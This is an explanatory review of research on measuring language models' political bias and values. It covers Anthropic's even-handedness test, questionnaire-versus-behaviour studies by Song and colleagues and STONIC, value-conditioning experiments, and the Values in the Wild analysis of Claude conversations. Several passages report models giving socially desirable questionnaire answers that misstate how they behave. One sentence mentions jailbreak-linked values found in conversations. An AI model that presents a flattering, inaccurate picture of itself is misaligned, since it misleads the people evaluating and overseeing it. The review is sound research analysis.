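Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests models with pairs of requests for the same kind of help, written from opposite political sides, such as one about Democratic and one about Republican healthcare policy. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and include requests for essays, stories, jokes and analysis. A model scores well on even-handedness if its two replies are similar in depth, engagement and quality of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies.

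| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Its own |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Its own |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Its own |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Its own |

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation. Claude's included instructions to be politically even-handed, while GPT-5 had no system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably change the results, so the gap of five or six points between Claude and GPT-5 may not reflect a difference between the models. Llama 4's much lower score is harder to explain by system prompts.

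Two competitors scored slightly higher than Claude, so the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, doesn't seem to have simply favoured its own maker. Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample, and it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time. Because most pairs pass, agreement would be high even by chance. Two graders that each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them. Agreement between the graders also can't show whether the criteria are right, since both follow Anthropic's instructions.

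A high score also doesn't show that a model has no default position. A model could write two equally good essays on request and still favour one side when the user doesn't specify one. Each request in a pair gets only one reply, so the results don't show how the model behaves in a long argument with a user.

### Matching a population

To compare models with voters, Röttger and colleagues matched 20 IssueBench issues to questions on iSideWith, a website where volunteers vote on political issues. They scored each party's voters by subtracting the share opposed from the share in favour, which gives a number from −1 to +1. They scored the models the same way, using the shares of positive and negative texts. On 17 of the 20 issues, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. Their average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans.

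On ten issues, the models were also more extreme than the voters of either party. Democrats are almost evenly split on the death penalty, at −0.04, while the models scored about −0.5. But Röttger and colleagues compare many texts by one model with single votes by many people. If one person who mildly objects to the death penalty wrote 1,000 short articles about it, they might well criticise it in nearly all of them and so score close to −1. A model that consistently expresses a mild view can therefore look extreme on this measure.

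The comparison also doesn't explain why the models resemble Democrats. As Röttger and colleagues point out, a model may support same-sex marriage because its developer trained it to encourage fairness and kindness, without reference to a party. And the 20 issues may not represent American politics as a whole.

It isn't clear that a model should match a population's views. OpenAI and Anthropic both want their assistants to avoid taking sides on contested questions, and an assistant that succeeded would match neither party. For example, an assistant that wrote only balanced texts about same-sex marriage would score 0. Republicans score −0.24 on that issue and Democrats about +0.9, so the assistant would appear to lean Republican.

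## Whether questionnaire scores predict what models write

The link between a language model's questionnaire scores and its replies seems to be weak, and some models may have none, although value scores do predict some behaviour in people. This matters because people who measure a model's values usually want to know how it will treat its users. For example, if an assistant rates benevolence well above achievement, a user might expect it to favour family when giving advice about a distant job.

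The most direct evidence comes from *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested eight open models, a smaller and a larger version from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS). They gave each model two of Schwartz's portrait questionnaires, the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21, and two questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits, such as agreeableness and extraversion. They then measured the probability each model assigned to a set of replies to real queries.

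### Value Portrait and its scores

The replies come from Value Portrait, a dataset that five of the paper's six authors had published earlier. It contains 104 real queries, which include messages to chatbots, letters to the advice column Dear Abby and posts on Reddit. Each query has five plausible replies, for a total of 520.

To link replies to values, the researchers asked 681 people to fill in the PVQ-21 and rate how similar the replies were to their own thinking. Each reply got about 46 ratings. The researchers tagged a reply with a value if its ratings correlated with people's scores on that value at 0.30 or higher, which gave 286 tags in all. A reply tagged "power" therefore appeals to people who care about power, even if it never mentions status or control.

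The models don't write anything in this test. Instead, the researchers compute the log-probability of each prewritten reply, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. It is always negative, and a reply is more probable the closer it is to zero. A model's score for a value *c* is

score(c) = (1/|S|) × Σ over queries in S of [average log P(reply | query) over the replies tagged with c]

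where *S* is the set of queries that have at least one reply tagged with *c*.

Suppose one query comes from the woman with the job offer. Two replies to it are tagged benevolence, with log-probabilities of −150 and −170, which average −160. A second query, about a quarrel between friends, has one benevolence reply at −140. The model's benevolence score is the average of −160 and −140, or −150. Achievement has one reply to the job offer query, at −165, and one to a query about an exam, at −185, so its score is −175. Benevolence therefore ranks above achievement in this model's reply profile.

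Most of that 25-point gap comes from comparing replies to different queries, rather than from choosing between the two values. On the job offer, where the replies answer the same query, the values are only 5 points apart. Length also affects the scores, because every extra token makes a reply less probable. If tokens average −1.5 each, a reply ten tokens longer scores 15 points lower.

### Questionnaire profiles and reply profiles

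Song and colleagues ranked the ten values for each model under each method and correlated the rankings. The PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 rankings had an average correlation of 0.74, but the reply ranking correlated at only 0.31 with the PVQ-40 and 0.28 with the PVQ-21. The gap was similar for personality, where the two questionnaires correlated at 0.77 with each other and at 0.26 and 0.11 with the replies. The correlation between replies and PVQ-40 answers varied widely by model, and was 0.72 for Qwen 2.5 72B but −0.08 for Qwen 3 30B.

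The 0.74 is a high standard for comparison, since the two value questionnaires share a format and much of their wording. The PVQ-40 and the replies also both rank benevolence near the top. It comes first in the reply profiles of seven models and second in the eighth, and it is in the PVQ-40's top three for all eight, counting ties. Power, however, ranks higher in the replies than on the PVQ-40 for every model. For Gemma 3 27B, it is last on the questionnaire and fifth in the replies.

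Even the agreement about benevolence may depend on the length of the replies. When Song and colleagues divided each log-probability by the number of tokens, the average correlations with the two questionnaires fell to −0.04 and −0.16. A second measure of agreement, which gives most weight to the top of the ranking, fell from 0.81 to 0.55 for the PVQ-40. The methods disagree under either scoring rule, so the main finding holds. But the reply profile changes so much with the scoring rule that it is not a firm standard for judging questionnaires.

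There is also no human figure to compare with the 0.31, because most participants rated replies to only eight queries, too few to give each person a reply profile. The researchers could test only whether a person's PVQ-21 answers helped predict their ratings of individual replies, using tags based on other people's data. The answers did help, but the partial correlation was just 0.06. Single ratings are much noisier than averages, so this figure can't be compared directly with the 0.31 or used to judge how closely a model's two profiles should match.

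### Do models recognise what an item measures?

A model that favours benevolence should rate all the benevolence portraits fairly high and give benevolence replies relatively high probabilities across different queries. Song and colleagues tested this by calculating how much of the variation in scores the values explain. On the PVQ-40, the values explained 53% on average, compared with the 23% expected by chance. In the reply probabilities, they explained about 4%, no better than chance. In a similar analysis of human ratings of the replies, the values explained about 8%, compared with 2% by chance. The replies therefore carry some information about values, but the models' probabilities don't reflect it.

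The researchers suspected that models answer questionnaires consistently because they can tell what each item measures. They showed seven of the models an item and the definition of a value or trait, and asked whether the item measured it. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that were right with the share of matching items it found, and has a maximum of 1. The average was 0.69 for the PVQ-40, 0.72 for the PVQ-21, and 0.80 or more for the personality questionnaires. For Value Portrait it was 0.09, while a model that always answered "yes" would have scored roughly 0.12.

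A PVQ-40 item describing someone who wants to be rich is plainly about power. But one Value Portrait item tagged for agreeableness is about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend, and nothing in its wording suggests agreeableness.

The low score for Value Portrait is partly due to its tags, which record who identifies with a reply rather than what it is about. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared the data behind these tags with the values that five automatic scoring methods found in the text of the same replies. The typical correlation was near zero for all five methods. People might also fail to guess the tags from the text, but Song and colleagues have no human results for this task.

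A person can recognise that a portrait is about wealth and still answer according to how much wealth matters to them. Recognising the topic makes an answer misleading only if it changes the answer, for instance through social desirability, the tendency to give the answer that looks good instead of the accurate one. Song and colleagues argue that this happens in models because developers train assistants to be helpful and harmless, which pushes them to give high ratings to items they recognise as benevolence and low ratings to items they recognise as power. Qwen 2.5 72B, for example, gave all three power portraits the same average rating of 1.5 out of 6.

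### Rewriting the questionnaires

To test this explanation, the researchers rewrote all 84 items of the PVQ-40 and the longer personality questionnaire, the BFI-44, to make their purpose less obvious. For example, a person who likes risks and adventure became someone who signs up for a cliff jump while the others watch, and a person who wants things clean and organised became someone with a label on every jar in the kitchen.

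| Average over eight models | Personality (BFI-44) | Values (PVQ-40) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition (F1), original → rewritten | 0.85 → 0.68 | 0.70 → 0.63 |
| Variation explained by the trait or value | 49% → 24% | 53% → 43% |
| Models in which it fell | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| p-value of the fall | 0.004 | 0.078 |
| Correlation with the reply profile | 0.26 → 0.46 | 0.31 → 0.42 |

The result is clear for personality but only suggestive for values, where a fall this large would happen about 8% of the time even if rewriting had no effect. The value items were also a weaker test, because the models could still recognise most of them after the rewrite.

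The answers may also have become less consistent because the rewritten items are more specific, which might have the same effect on anyone's answers. Labelled jars and higher spending on the army both count as security in the rewritten PVQ-40, but a person could easily care about one and not the other. Greater specificity can't easily explain the last row of the table, though, because items that were simply noisier should have agreed less with the reply profiles, and the rewritten items agreed more.

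A comparison of four base models with the assistants made from them gives more direct evidence about social desirability. On the original PVQ-40, instruction tuning raised the share of variation explained by values from 42% to 61%. On the rewritten items, the share stayed at 45%. The effect of tuning was smaller on the rewritten items in all four pairs, but with only four pairs the p-value can't be lower than 0.0625.

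Instruction tuning also raised the ratings for benevolence, universalism and agreeableness in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 0.88 points. The scores for the matching replies rose in seven comparisons and fell in five, with an average change of zero. Training therefore raised the models' ratings of their own kindness without consistently raising the probability of the replies that kind people identify with. It changed the reply profiles in other ways that were similar in all four pairs but didn't match the changes on the questionnaire.

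### Demographic personas

Researchers often use persona prompts to simulate survey respondents, which assumes that a model can answer as, say, an 80-year-old would. Song and colleagues gave seven models eight personas that differed in gender, age, politics or education. They compared the resulting changes in the models' value profiles with real differences between groups in the European Social Survey. Their measure, cosine similarity, is 1 when the changes and the real differences point in the same direction, 0 when unrelated and −1 when opposite.

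On the PVQ-40, the average similarity was 0.60. It was highest for the persona aged 20 to 39, at 0.95, and close to zero for women (0.06) and university graduates (0.10). For the reply probabilities, the average similarity was −0.03. The questionnaire answers also exaggerated the differences between groups, moving more than three times as far as the human averages did, relative to the spread of each profile.

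The −0.03 is an average of large positive and negative numbers, so it does not mean that personas hardly affected the replies. The similarity was −0.59 for men and +0.62 for women, and −0.69 for right-wing personas and +0.65 for left-wing ones. Song and colleagues describe these changes as incoherent. A simpler explanation is that giving the model any persona changes its replies in much the same way. Men and women differ from the overall average in opposite directions, so the same change would match one group and be the reverse of the other.

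### Answers that models write themselves

A model might never write any of the five prewritten replies. To check this, Song and colleagues had each model write ten replies of its own to every query. For both Gemma models, all ten were typically more probable than the most probable prewritten reply. The GPT-OSS models usually showed the opposite pattern, though this may only be because their own replies were longer. The prompts for letters and Reddit posts were also unusual, because the model had to react as if it were in the situation itself, while a real assistant would advise the writer.

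The study covers only open models, because the method needs their probabilities. It also relies on a single set of items, in which self-direction, for example, has just 11 tagged replies.

STONIC avoids the problem of fixed replies by letting models write their own. Chetvergov and colleagues used 5,144 situations from four datasets, including Value Portrait, and tested 35 open-model configurations, 15 of them base models. Each model rated possible replies one at a time, chose between pairs of replies presented in both orders, and wrote its own answer. Software labelled the written answers with Schwartz values. The models also took the PVQ-40 questionnaire.

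Across the 14 configurations in this comparison, the median correlation between PVQ-40 answers and free answers was 0.04. This agrees with Song and colleagues' result, but the value labels on the free answers are too unreliable for an exact estimate. The main scorer found no values in 47% of the free answers, while another found several in 96% of them. Three human annotators agreed only moderately on a sample of 200. Labeling errors push the correlation toward zero, so the 0.04 could come from a weak relationship between the two sets of answers, bad labels or both.

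Bad labels are probably not the whole explanation, because the free answers had a higher median correlation, 0.43, with the models' ratings of concrete replies to the same situations. Part of that correlation comes from the situations themselves, since almost any reply about debt will involve security. Chetvergov and colleagues found that the value profiles from ratings and free answers were only slightly more similar for the same situation than for randomly paired situations.

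Ratings of concrete replies predicted choices better. In all 17 configurations with usable data, models tended to choose the reply they had rated higher, at a median rate of 73%, counting ties as half. Ten of the 17 also met the study's strict requirements for coverage and consistency across datasets. Ratings can therefore help predict a model's later choices, at least when both concern the same replies.

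Even then, a model may rate one kind of reply highest and write another. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a reply about support and financial advice. When it had to choose between pairs of replies, it picked a different reply all eight times that reply appeared. The answer it wrote itself was about legal options, safety and regaining control.

Other studies have found similar gaps between stated values and actions. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared the values that models stated with the actions they took in cultural and social scenarios. The alignment rates for GPT-3.5 Turbo were mostly below 0.25, and the highest rate for any model was 0.653, for GPT-4o-mini. Both models are now old. Kovač and colleagues, cited by Didenko and colleagues, found correlations below 0.3 between models' values and their behaviour in a donation task. These results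 are consistent with Nunes and colleagues' finding that the abstract principles of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 conflicted with their judgments of vignettes.

### Changing values on purpose

Some studies do find that values and behaviour move together, but they change the values first. *Teaching Values to Machines* told seven models to imagine being a person who greatly values power, benevolence or another of Schwartz's ten values. Under each prompt, the models filled in the PVQ-40 and five measures of behaviour and personality. The study then compared the links between values and behaviour in the models with those in people. The two patterns had an average correlation of 0.78 for a game in which players divide money between themselves and charity, 0.73 for questions about everyday behaviour, and only 0.39 for a scale of helping and sharing.

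Most of this behaviour data consists of more questionnaire answers, including reports of everyday activities that a chatbot can't do. The prompt could also have changed the two sets of answers separately, as it could have in Abdulhai and colleagues' donation experiment.

In a variation that comes closer to testing whether scores predict behaviour, the researchers replaced the description of a value with a completed PVQ-40, so the models had to work out the person's priorities from the ratings. The average correlation with the human pattern fell from 0.59 to 0.42. GPT-OSS-120B did as well with the ratings as with the description, but Qwen3 235B's correlation fell from 0.56 to 0.17.

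For *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025), Nie, Mai and colleagues wrote 594 descriptions of the ten values and recorded how three small open models rated them from 1 to 6. For each value, they then trained a copy of each model to rate that value's descriptions 1 and keep its original ratings for everything else. On new descriptions, ratings of the target value fell by an average of 2.3 to 2.6 points, while ratings of the other values moved by less than 0.6. As a control, they trained another copy in the same way to keep all its original ratings.

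To test whether the change carried over, they used Reddit posts whose writers ask whether they behaved badly. In one, the writer has just got out of debt and refuses to lend a friend a large sum. A model that gives less weight to security should be more likely to blame the writer. GPT-4o labelled each post with a value and the expected direction of its effect, and two people who checked 290 of these labels found them mostly reasonable.

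The models had to give one of three verdicts. The gain for each post is

gain = Δp(expected verdict) − Δp(opposite verdict) + 0.5 × Δp(remaining verdict)

where Δp is the difference in probability between the trained copy and the control. Suppose the probability of blaming the writer rises from 30% to 40%, the probability of clearing the writer falls from 60% to 48%, and the neutral verdict rises from 10% to 12%. The gain is 10 + 12 + 1, or 23%.

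The average gain was 18.5% for Qwen3 8B, 10.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.1% for Falcon3 7B. This measure counts probability twice when it moves directly from one verdict to the opposite one, so even Qwen's gain corresponds to a shift of only about 9 percentage points. Five values, including security and benevolence, had a significant effect in all three models.

Training also affected choices in a text-based game that rewards players for reaching goals. Models trained to rate achievement low scored fewer points, as expected, but training against power had mixed effects. Nie and colleagues didn't test open-ended advice, so it isn't clear whether the training would change what a model writes to a user.

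### Why an intervention is not a prediction

These experiments show that training or prompting can change ratings and behaviour together. They don't show that the ratings of an unaltered model predict its behaviour. In this invented example, two models rate benevolence and advise many users who must choose between a job and their family:

| | Rating before training | Advice favouring family | Rating after training | Advice favouring family |
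|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5.5 | 40% | 1.5 | 25% |
| Model B | 4.5 | 60% | 1.5 | 45% |

Training against benevolence lowers both models' ratings and makes their advice favour family less often. But before training, the model with the higher rating favours family less often than the other. After training, the two have the same rating, yet the share of their advice that favours family still differs by 20 percentage points.

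In the successful interventions, training on ratings alone changed models' verdicts on Reddit posts, which suggests that questionnaire answers are not completely separate from everything else a model does. But that link may not be useful for prediction. Nie and colleagues moved the target ratings by more than two points, whereas unaltered models already rate most values fairly high. Small differences near the top of the scale could easily come from wording or social desirability.

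When Nie and colleagues trained three models against conformity, the models rated new descriptions of it lower, but the average gain on the Reddit posts was slightly negative in all three. Someone who checked only the ratings would have concluded that the training had worked. The researchers noticed that most of their conformity descriptions were about following rules and showing restraint, while their descriptions of other values were more often about doing something. When they rewrote the conformity descriptions to be more active, the average gain became positive in all three models, at 2% to 4%.

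## Extracting values from real conversations

Questionnaire scores predict little of what models write, so some researchers list the values in a model's replies to real users instead. The results depend on how accurately the annotator judges which values a reply expresses.

The main study of this kind is *Values in the Wild*, in which Huang and colleagues analysed conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

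### From 700,000 conversations to five groups of values

The researchers took a random sample of 700,000 conversations that users on the free and Pro plans had with Claude between 18 and 25 February 2025. In 91% of them the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To protect users' privacy, only Claude models read the conversations.

A small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, first rated each conversation on a four-level scale for how much subjective judgment it required. Asking for the capital of France is level 1, asking how photosynthesis works is level 2, planning two weeks in Italy is level 3, and asking whether to become a vegetarian is level 4. The researchers kept levels 3 and 4, which left 308,210 conversations, or 44.0%. Level 3 is broad and also includes questions about how to structure a computer program or market a product.

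Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each remaining conversation and listed the values in the assistant's messages. Huang and colleagues count as a value any normative consideration that seems to guide a reply. Their prompt directed the annotator to four kinds of evidence:

- the assistant endorses the user's values and helps the user achieve them
- it promotes something through its own choices and framing
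- it raises a consideration that the user hadn't mentioned
- it redirects or reframes a request

The annotator wrote two or three sentences of reasoning, followed by labels of one to four words each, or "none".

The system discarded labels that came from only one or a few conversations and checked the rest for private details. The researchers received totals, such as the number of conversations with a given label. They couldn't open a conversation to find out why it had that label, and by default they could relate only two features at a time, such as values and tasks.

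This left 3,307 different labels. To group them, software turned each label into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and put labels with similar numbers together. A language model named the groups, merged duplicates and assigned each label to a group. The software then repeated the process on the groups. The researchers had asked for five groups at the top and the same rate of shrinkage at each of the three steps:

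(5 / 3,307)^(1/3) ≈ 0.115

At that rate, the labels would form about 380 groups, then 44, then 5. The final taxonomy has 266, 26 and 5, perhaps because the model merged more groups than planned. The researchers edited the names by hand. The number of top-level groups therefore reflects the researchers' settings and isn't a finding about Claude, since they would have got eight groups from the same labels if they had asked for eight.

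### One conversation through the pipeline

Suppose the woman with the job offer describes it to the assistant and adds that being close to her family matters a lot to her. As before, the assistant mentions her debts and her ageing parents, and suggests asking the employer about working from home one week a month. She asks for a draft of that request, and the assistant writes a short, courteous email. The pipeline might produce this:

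| Step | Possible output |
|---|---|
| Subjectivity | Level 4, so the conversation stays in the sample |
| Assistant's values, stated or implied | Financial security, family bonds, personal agency, professionalism |
| Assistant's values, stated only | None |
| User's values | Family bonds |

"Professionalism" comes from the email, which is courteous because emails to employers usually are. The user mentioned the salary, but "financial security" is not listed among her values because the prompt for users counts only what they say they care about. If the annotator had also written "rail commuter wellbeing", the system would have dropped that label unless enough other conversations shared it.

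Huang and colleagues published the output for two conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In one, a user wants the assistant to confirm that currency trading is against Islamic law. The assistant describes both scholarly positions and twice recommends asking a qualified scholar. The annotator listed epistemic humility, religious respect, neutrality and deference to expertise. In the other, a user wants shorter product titles for a website that sells artificial food. The filter also classified this conversation as subjective, and the annotator listed helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence.

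The labels for the trading conversation describe how the assistant handled a contested question, while those for the product titles mostly describe competent editing. Both sets count equally in the totals.

### What Claude expressed

The annotator found an average of 4.0 values per conversation and wrote "none" for only 1.4% of conversations. The top-level groups divide the mentions as follows:

| Group | Share of all mentions | What it covers |
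|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | Efficiency, quality, getting things done |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | Rigour, logical consistency, learning |
| Social | 21.4% | Relationships, respect, community |
| Protective | 13.9% | Safety, security, ethical treatment |
| Personal | 11.1% | Growth, self-expression, autonomy |

Helpfulness was the most common single value, appearing in 23.4% of conversations, followed by professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). Efficiency came next, at only 6.6%. These figures are shares of conversations, while those in the table are shares of mentions, so the two can't be compared directly.

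Huang and colleagues also report that the five most common values make up nearly 24% of all mentions. This is consistent with the 23.4% figure for helpfulness alone, which is a share of conversations rather than mentions. The five values' shares of conversations add up to 94.6%, so 100 conversations contain about 95 mentions of these values. At 4.0 mentions per conversation, the same 100 conversations contain 400 mentions in total, and 94.6/400 is 23.7%. Helpfulness therefore accounts for about 6% of mentions.

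The five percentages add up to 94.6%, but a single conversation can contain several of the values. The share of conversations with at least one could be anywhere from 23.4%, if the other four occurred only in conversations that contained the most common one, to 94.6%, if no two ever occurred together.

Three quarters of the labels each appeared less than 0.04% of the time, or in fewer than 125 conversations if that figure is a share of the sample. These rare labels include "filial piety", "architectural clarity" and "national security". A few, such as "sexual exploitation" and "amorality", were values Anthropic would not want Claude to express. They were concentrated in particular tasks, and the researchers reported these cases to Anthropic's safety teams as possible jailbreaks, or successful attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A questionnaire would probably miss such cases, because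 they depend on what a few users do to the model.

### Comparison with Schwartz's values

Huang and colleagues believe every value in Schwartz's theory has an equivalent in their taxonomy, but some of their matches are loose. For example, they pair stimulation with groups such as "playfulness and humor", but an assistant can write a playful limerick on request without any desire for excitement.

The match is weaker in the other direction. Practical and epistemic values make up 53.6% of Claude's mentions, and few lists of human values include anything like "logical coherence". Schwartz asked people what guides their lives, whereas the annotator described work that an assistant had just done. The taxonomy also divides values more finely by topic. It separates the autonomy of patients, learners and teams from personal autonomy, while most of these would fall under self-direction in Schwartz's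 list of ten values.

The two lists also differ in structure. Schwartz's circle predicts which values will conflict, but the taxonomy groups labels only by similarity of meaning. In the job offer, financial security conflicts with family bonds, but the taxonomy has no way to record this.

A low count also doesn't mean that a value is unimportant to the model. A model that fills in a questionnaire has to rate every value, but in conversations a value may be absent because no user raised the subject. Dominance over other people, one of the 19 values in Schwartz's refined theory, is among the rarest and least welcome labels in the taxonomy. This could be because Claude avoids it, or because requests for marketing copy rarely call for it.

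### Is helpfulness a value or a job description?

An assistant's job is to help, so it is debatable whether its helpfulness is evidence of its values. The people who checked the annotator's output had trouble distinguishing ordinary helpfulness from replies that went further. Huang and colleagues considered removing such baseline values but kept them because they make up a large part of what Claude expresses. They also note that helpfulness and transparency recur across many kinds of task. Schwartz requires values to hold across situations, and Huang and colleagues suggest that these recurring values may guide Claude in a way potentially analogous to human values.

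Showing helpfulness in many conversations is weak evidence that an assistant values it beyond its role, because the assistant has the same role in every conversation. A translator is accurate with every client whether or not accuracy matters to her outside work. To find out whether an assistant values helpfulness in this stronger sense, we would need cases where helping conflicts with something else, such as honesty, and a record of which one the assistant chose.

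Claude tries to help in nearly all of its replies, so the 23.4% is better read as how often the annotator mentioned helpfulness than as how often Claude was helpful. From the published counts of which values occur together, we can calculate that helpfulness appeared in about 28% of conversations where the annotator found no user values, but in only about 18% of the others. We would expect this if "helpfulness" were partly a default label for conversations where nothing more specific stood out, though conversations without user values may also contain more routine work.

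The annotator's choice of words also affects the ranking. It used "technical excellence", "technical competence" and "technical precision" as separate labels, so each has a lower share than a single label for technical skill would. If it nearly always used one word for helping, helpfulness would rank higher for that reason alone. The upper levels of the taxonomy correct for this if the clustering groups the synonyms together.

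A different problem arises when users request texts that themselves express values. If Claude writes a prayer for a user, "religious devotion" guides the wording, so it fits the study's definition of an AI value, but it would be odd to conclude that Claude is devout. Huang and colleagues report this as one of the difficulties they had during validation, and it was worse for real-world texts such as advertisements than for fiction.

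### What the reviewers checked

Six people reviewed the pipeline's output for 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback for research. They accepted the list of AI values for 79 of the conversations (98.8%) and the list of users' values for 93.8%. In a separate check on 90 conversations, the subjectivity filter classified 97.8% correctly.

The reviewers were told to think of the values they would have listed themselves, then check that the model's list covered them and that its reasoning didn't infer too much or too little. This is a reasonable test for invented or badly mistaken labels, and the annotator did well on it. But accepting a plausible list is much easier than producing the same list independently. For the job offer, a reviewer might accept "financial security, family bonds, personal agency", but might equally have accepted "pragmatism, parental wellbeing, flexibility",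 which shares no label with the first list. Either list would count as correct, although they would add to the totals for different values.

Huang and colleagues did not test agreement between reviewers, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Eighty conversations are also too few to check rare labels, since a value that occurs in 0.01% of conversations would probably not appear among them. People who send feedback may also have had unusual conversations.

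Research that reused the taxonomy gives a better idea of how far annotators agree. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate who was to blame in 1,000 dilemmas from Reddit. They reduced the taxonomy to 48 values relevant to such disputes, and Gemini 2.5 Flash tagged each of the models' explanations with up to five of them. To compare two sets of tags, they used

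overlap = number of values in both sets / number of values in either set

If two annotators each choose five values and share three, the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. If they share four, it is 4/6, or 0.67.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash compared with | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Itself, with other random seeds and temperatures | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 | 0.55 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.53 |
| A person | 0.53 |

This is far above chance, because two random sets of five from 48 values would typically share one value or none. It is good enough for comparing averages over thousands of texts, which is how Sachdeva and van Nuenen used it. But even when the same model tagged the same text twice, about one value in five typically changed. Huang and colleagues' annotator had no fixed list and could choose any wording, so its exact labels probably varied more.

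Sachdeva and van Nuenen point out that the reused taxonomy comes from assistant-style conversations with one family of models. If GPT-4.1 regularly expressed a value that Claude almost never does, the taxonomy might have no label for it.

### Claude as a judge of Claude

Both the assistant and the annotator were Claude models, so they may share blind spots. Huang and colleagues note that Claude may be predisposed to see helpfulness because its training emphasises it, but may also be better than other models at recognising the principles behind Claude's replies. The prompt didn't name the assistant, but Claude's style often makes it recognisable.

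The comparison between annotators is somewhat reassuring. Replacing Gemini with GPT-5 lowered the overlap only from 0.64 to 0.55, so most of the disagreement already existed within one model. However, models from different companies can share a bias, since all of them are trained to be helpful assistants. The wording of the prompt could matter just as much. Its first instruction is to look for the assistant helping users achieve what they value, which is close to asking for "helpfulness".

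Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns outside researchers who work with the same analysis system about a related problem. If a question requires an answer for every conversation, Claude will supply one even with very little evidence. For example, it might conclude that users who want book recommendations dislike running. The appendix recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable".

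Huang and colleagues' prompt allowed the annotator to answer "none", but it hardly ever did so for the assistant. This is surprising, because Huang and colleagues write that some conversations in the sample contained no discernible values and that many software discussions involve technical preferences instead. Other annotators have a very different threshold. Chetvergov and colleagues' main scorer, for instance, found no values in nearly half of models' free answers. The texts and value lists differed, so we can't tell which threshold is right, but an average of 4.0 values per conversation clearly depends on the annotator as well as on Claude.

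Anthropic also cautions that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, and recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is. The boundaries between the five top-level groups are therefore partly arbitrary. For instance, "accessibility" could reasonably be a practical value or a social one. The finding that practical and epistemic values outnumber personal ones is less likely to depend on where those boundaries are drawn.

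### Implied values and users' values

Most of the values the annotator found were implied, not stated. When a user complains that their job doesn't suit them, Claude might suggest reshaping the role, which the researchers would label "personal agency", or treating it as a chance to learn, which they would label "professional growth". Inferring values from suggestions is sensible when a model seldom states them. But the same suggestion can fit several values. A suggestion to work from home one week a month could express personal agency, family bonds or pragmatism, and the reply doesn't contain enough information to tell which.

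Huang and colleagues ran a second version of the prompt that counted only values the assistant stated outright. The results were very different, with prominent values now including intellectual honesty (2.6%), harm prevention (0.9%) and epistemic humility (0.8%). But the second prompt also told the annotator to ignore ordinary politeness and professionalism unless the assistant particularly emphasised them, which excluded some of the most common values. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the change is due to counting only stated values, or establish that Claude talks about ethics but acts on professionalism.

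The researchers used a similarly strict rule for users. To respect their privacy, the annotator listed only values that users stated. If someone choosing between a resort and a campground for a reunion says that the trip should strengthen family bonds, the annotator lists "family bonds" but not "economic inclusivity", even if the user mentions the prices. The annotator found 2,483 different user values, but none in 54.9% of conversations. The most common value, authenticity, appeared in only 3.8%. It was most frequent when users wanted marketing content, fiction or career materials, so it may describe the text they wanted more than the users themselves.

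Huang and colleagues expected users to show fewer values under the stricter rule. But they also report that Claude's values are concentrated in a few labels while users' values are more evenly spread, and they attribute this to the assistant's consistent role and people's diverse priorities. Part of the contrast may come from the stricter rule for users, since none of the examples they give of Claude's stated values is above 2.6%, which is close to the range for users. It also isn't surprising that many different people, across hundreds of thousands of conversations, show more variety than mostly one model.

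In the same study, the share of conversations found to contain user values depended on the rule for counting them. It was 45.1% when the annotator counted only stated values, and 64.3% when the prompt for classifying Claude's responses to users' values also included values that users "strongly imply". The conversations were the same, so the difference comes from the instructions and perhaps some noise in the labelling.

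The lists also don't record who raised a value first. "Family bonds" is in both lists for the job offer because the woman mentioned her family and the assistant then did too. The totals alone therefore don't show how much of what Claude expresses comes from its users.

### How much of this is advice?

*Values in the Wild* opens with a student asking for career advice, but such requests seem to be a small part of what people ask chatbots. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) had GPT-4o-mini classify the opening messages of 10,000 English conversations from WildChat. Only 92 (about 0.9%) asked for personal advice. Of those, 23 contained a value tension, meaning at least two values from different groups in Schwartz's theory were central to the request.

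The 0.9% share is far below the 44% of Claude conversations that passed the subjectivity filter, probably mainly because the two studies counted different things. Huang and colleagues count a request to design an app or write a marketing plan as subjective, but it isn't personal advice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also looked only at the first message, so they missed people who began with a factual question and raised their real problem later. For this reason, they call their estimate of value tensions conservative. The two studies also covered different users and models.

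The count could also be too high, because when a category is this rare, even a few false positives can make up a large share of it. If GPT-4o-mini had wrongly flagged one in 200 of the other requests, about half of the 92 would be mistakes.

If Claude.ai had the same shares as WildChat, about 6,400 of the original 700,000 conversations would open with a request for personal advice, and about 1,600 of those would contain a value tension. Even if all 6,400 passed the filter, they would make up only 2% of the final sample. The overall frequencies therefore mainly reflect how Claude writes, codes and plans, and they are nearly as indirect as a questionnaire for learning how it weighs family against salary.

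### Standards that an assistant fails to meet

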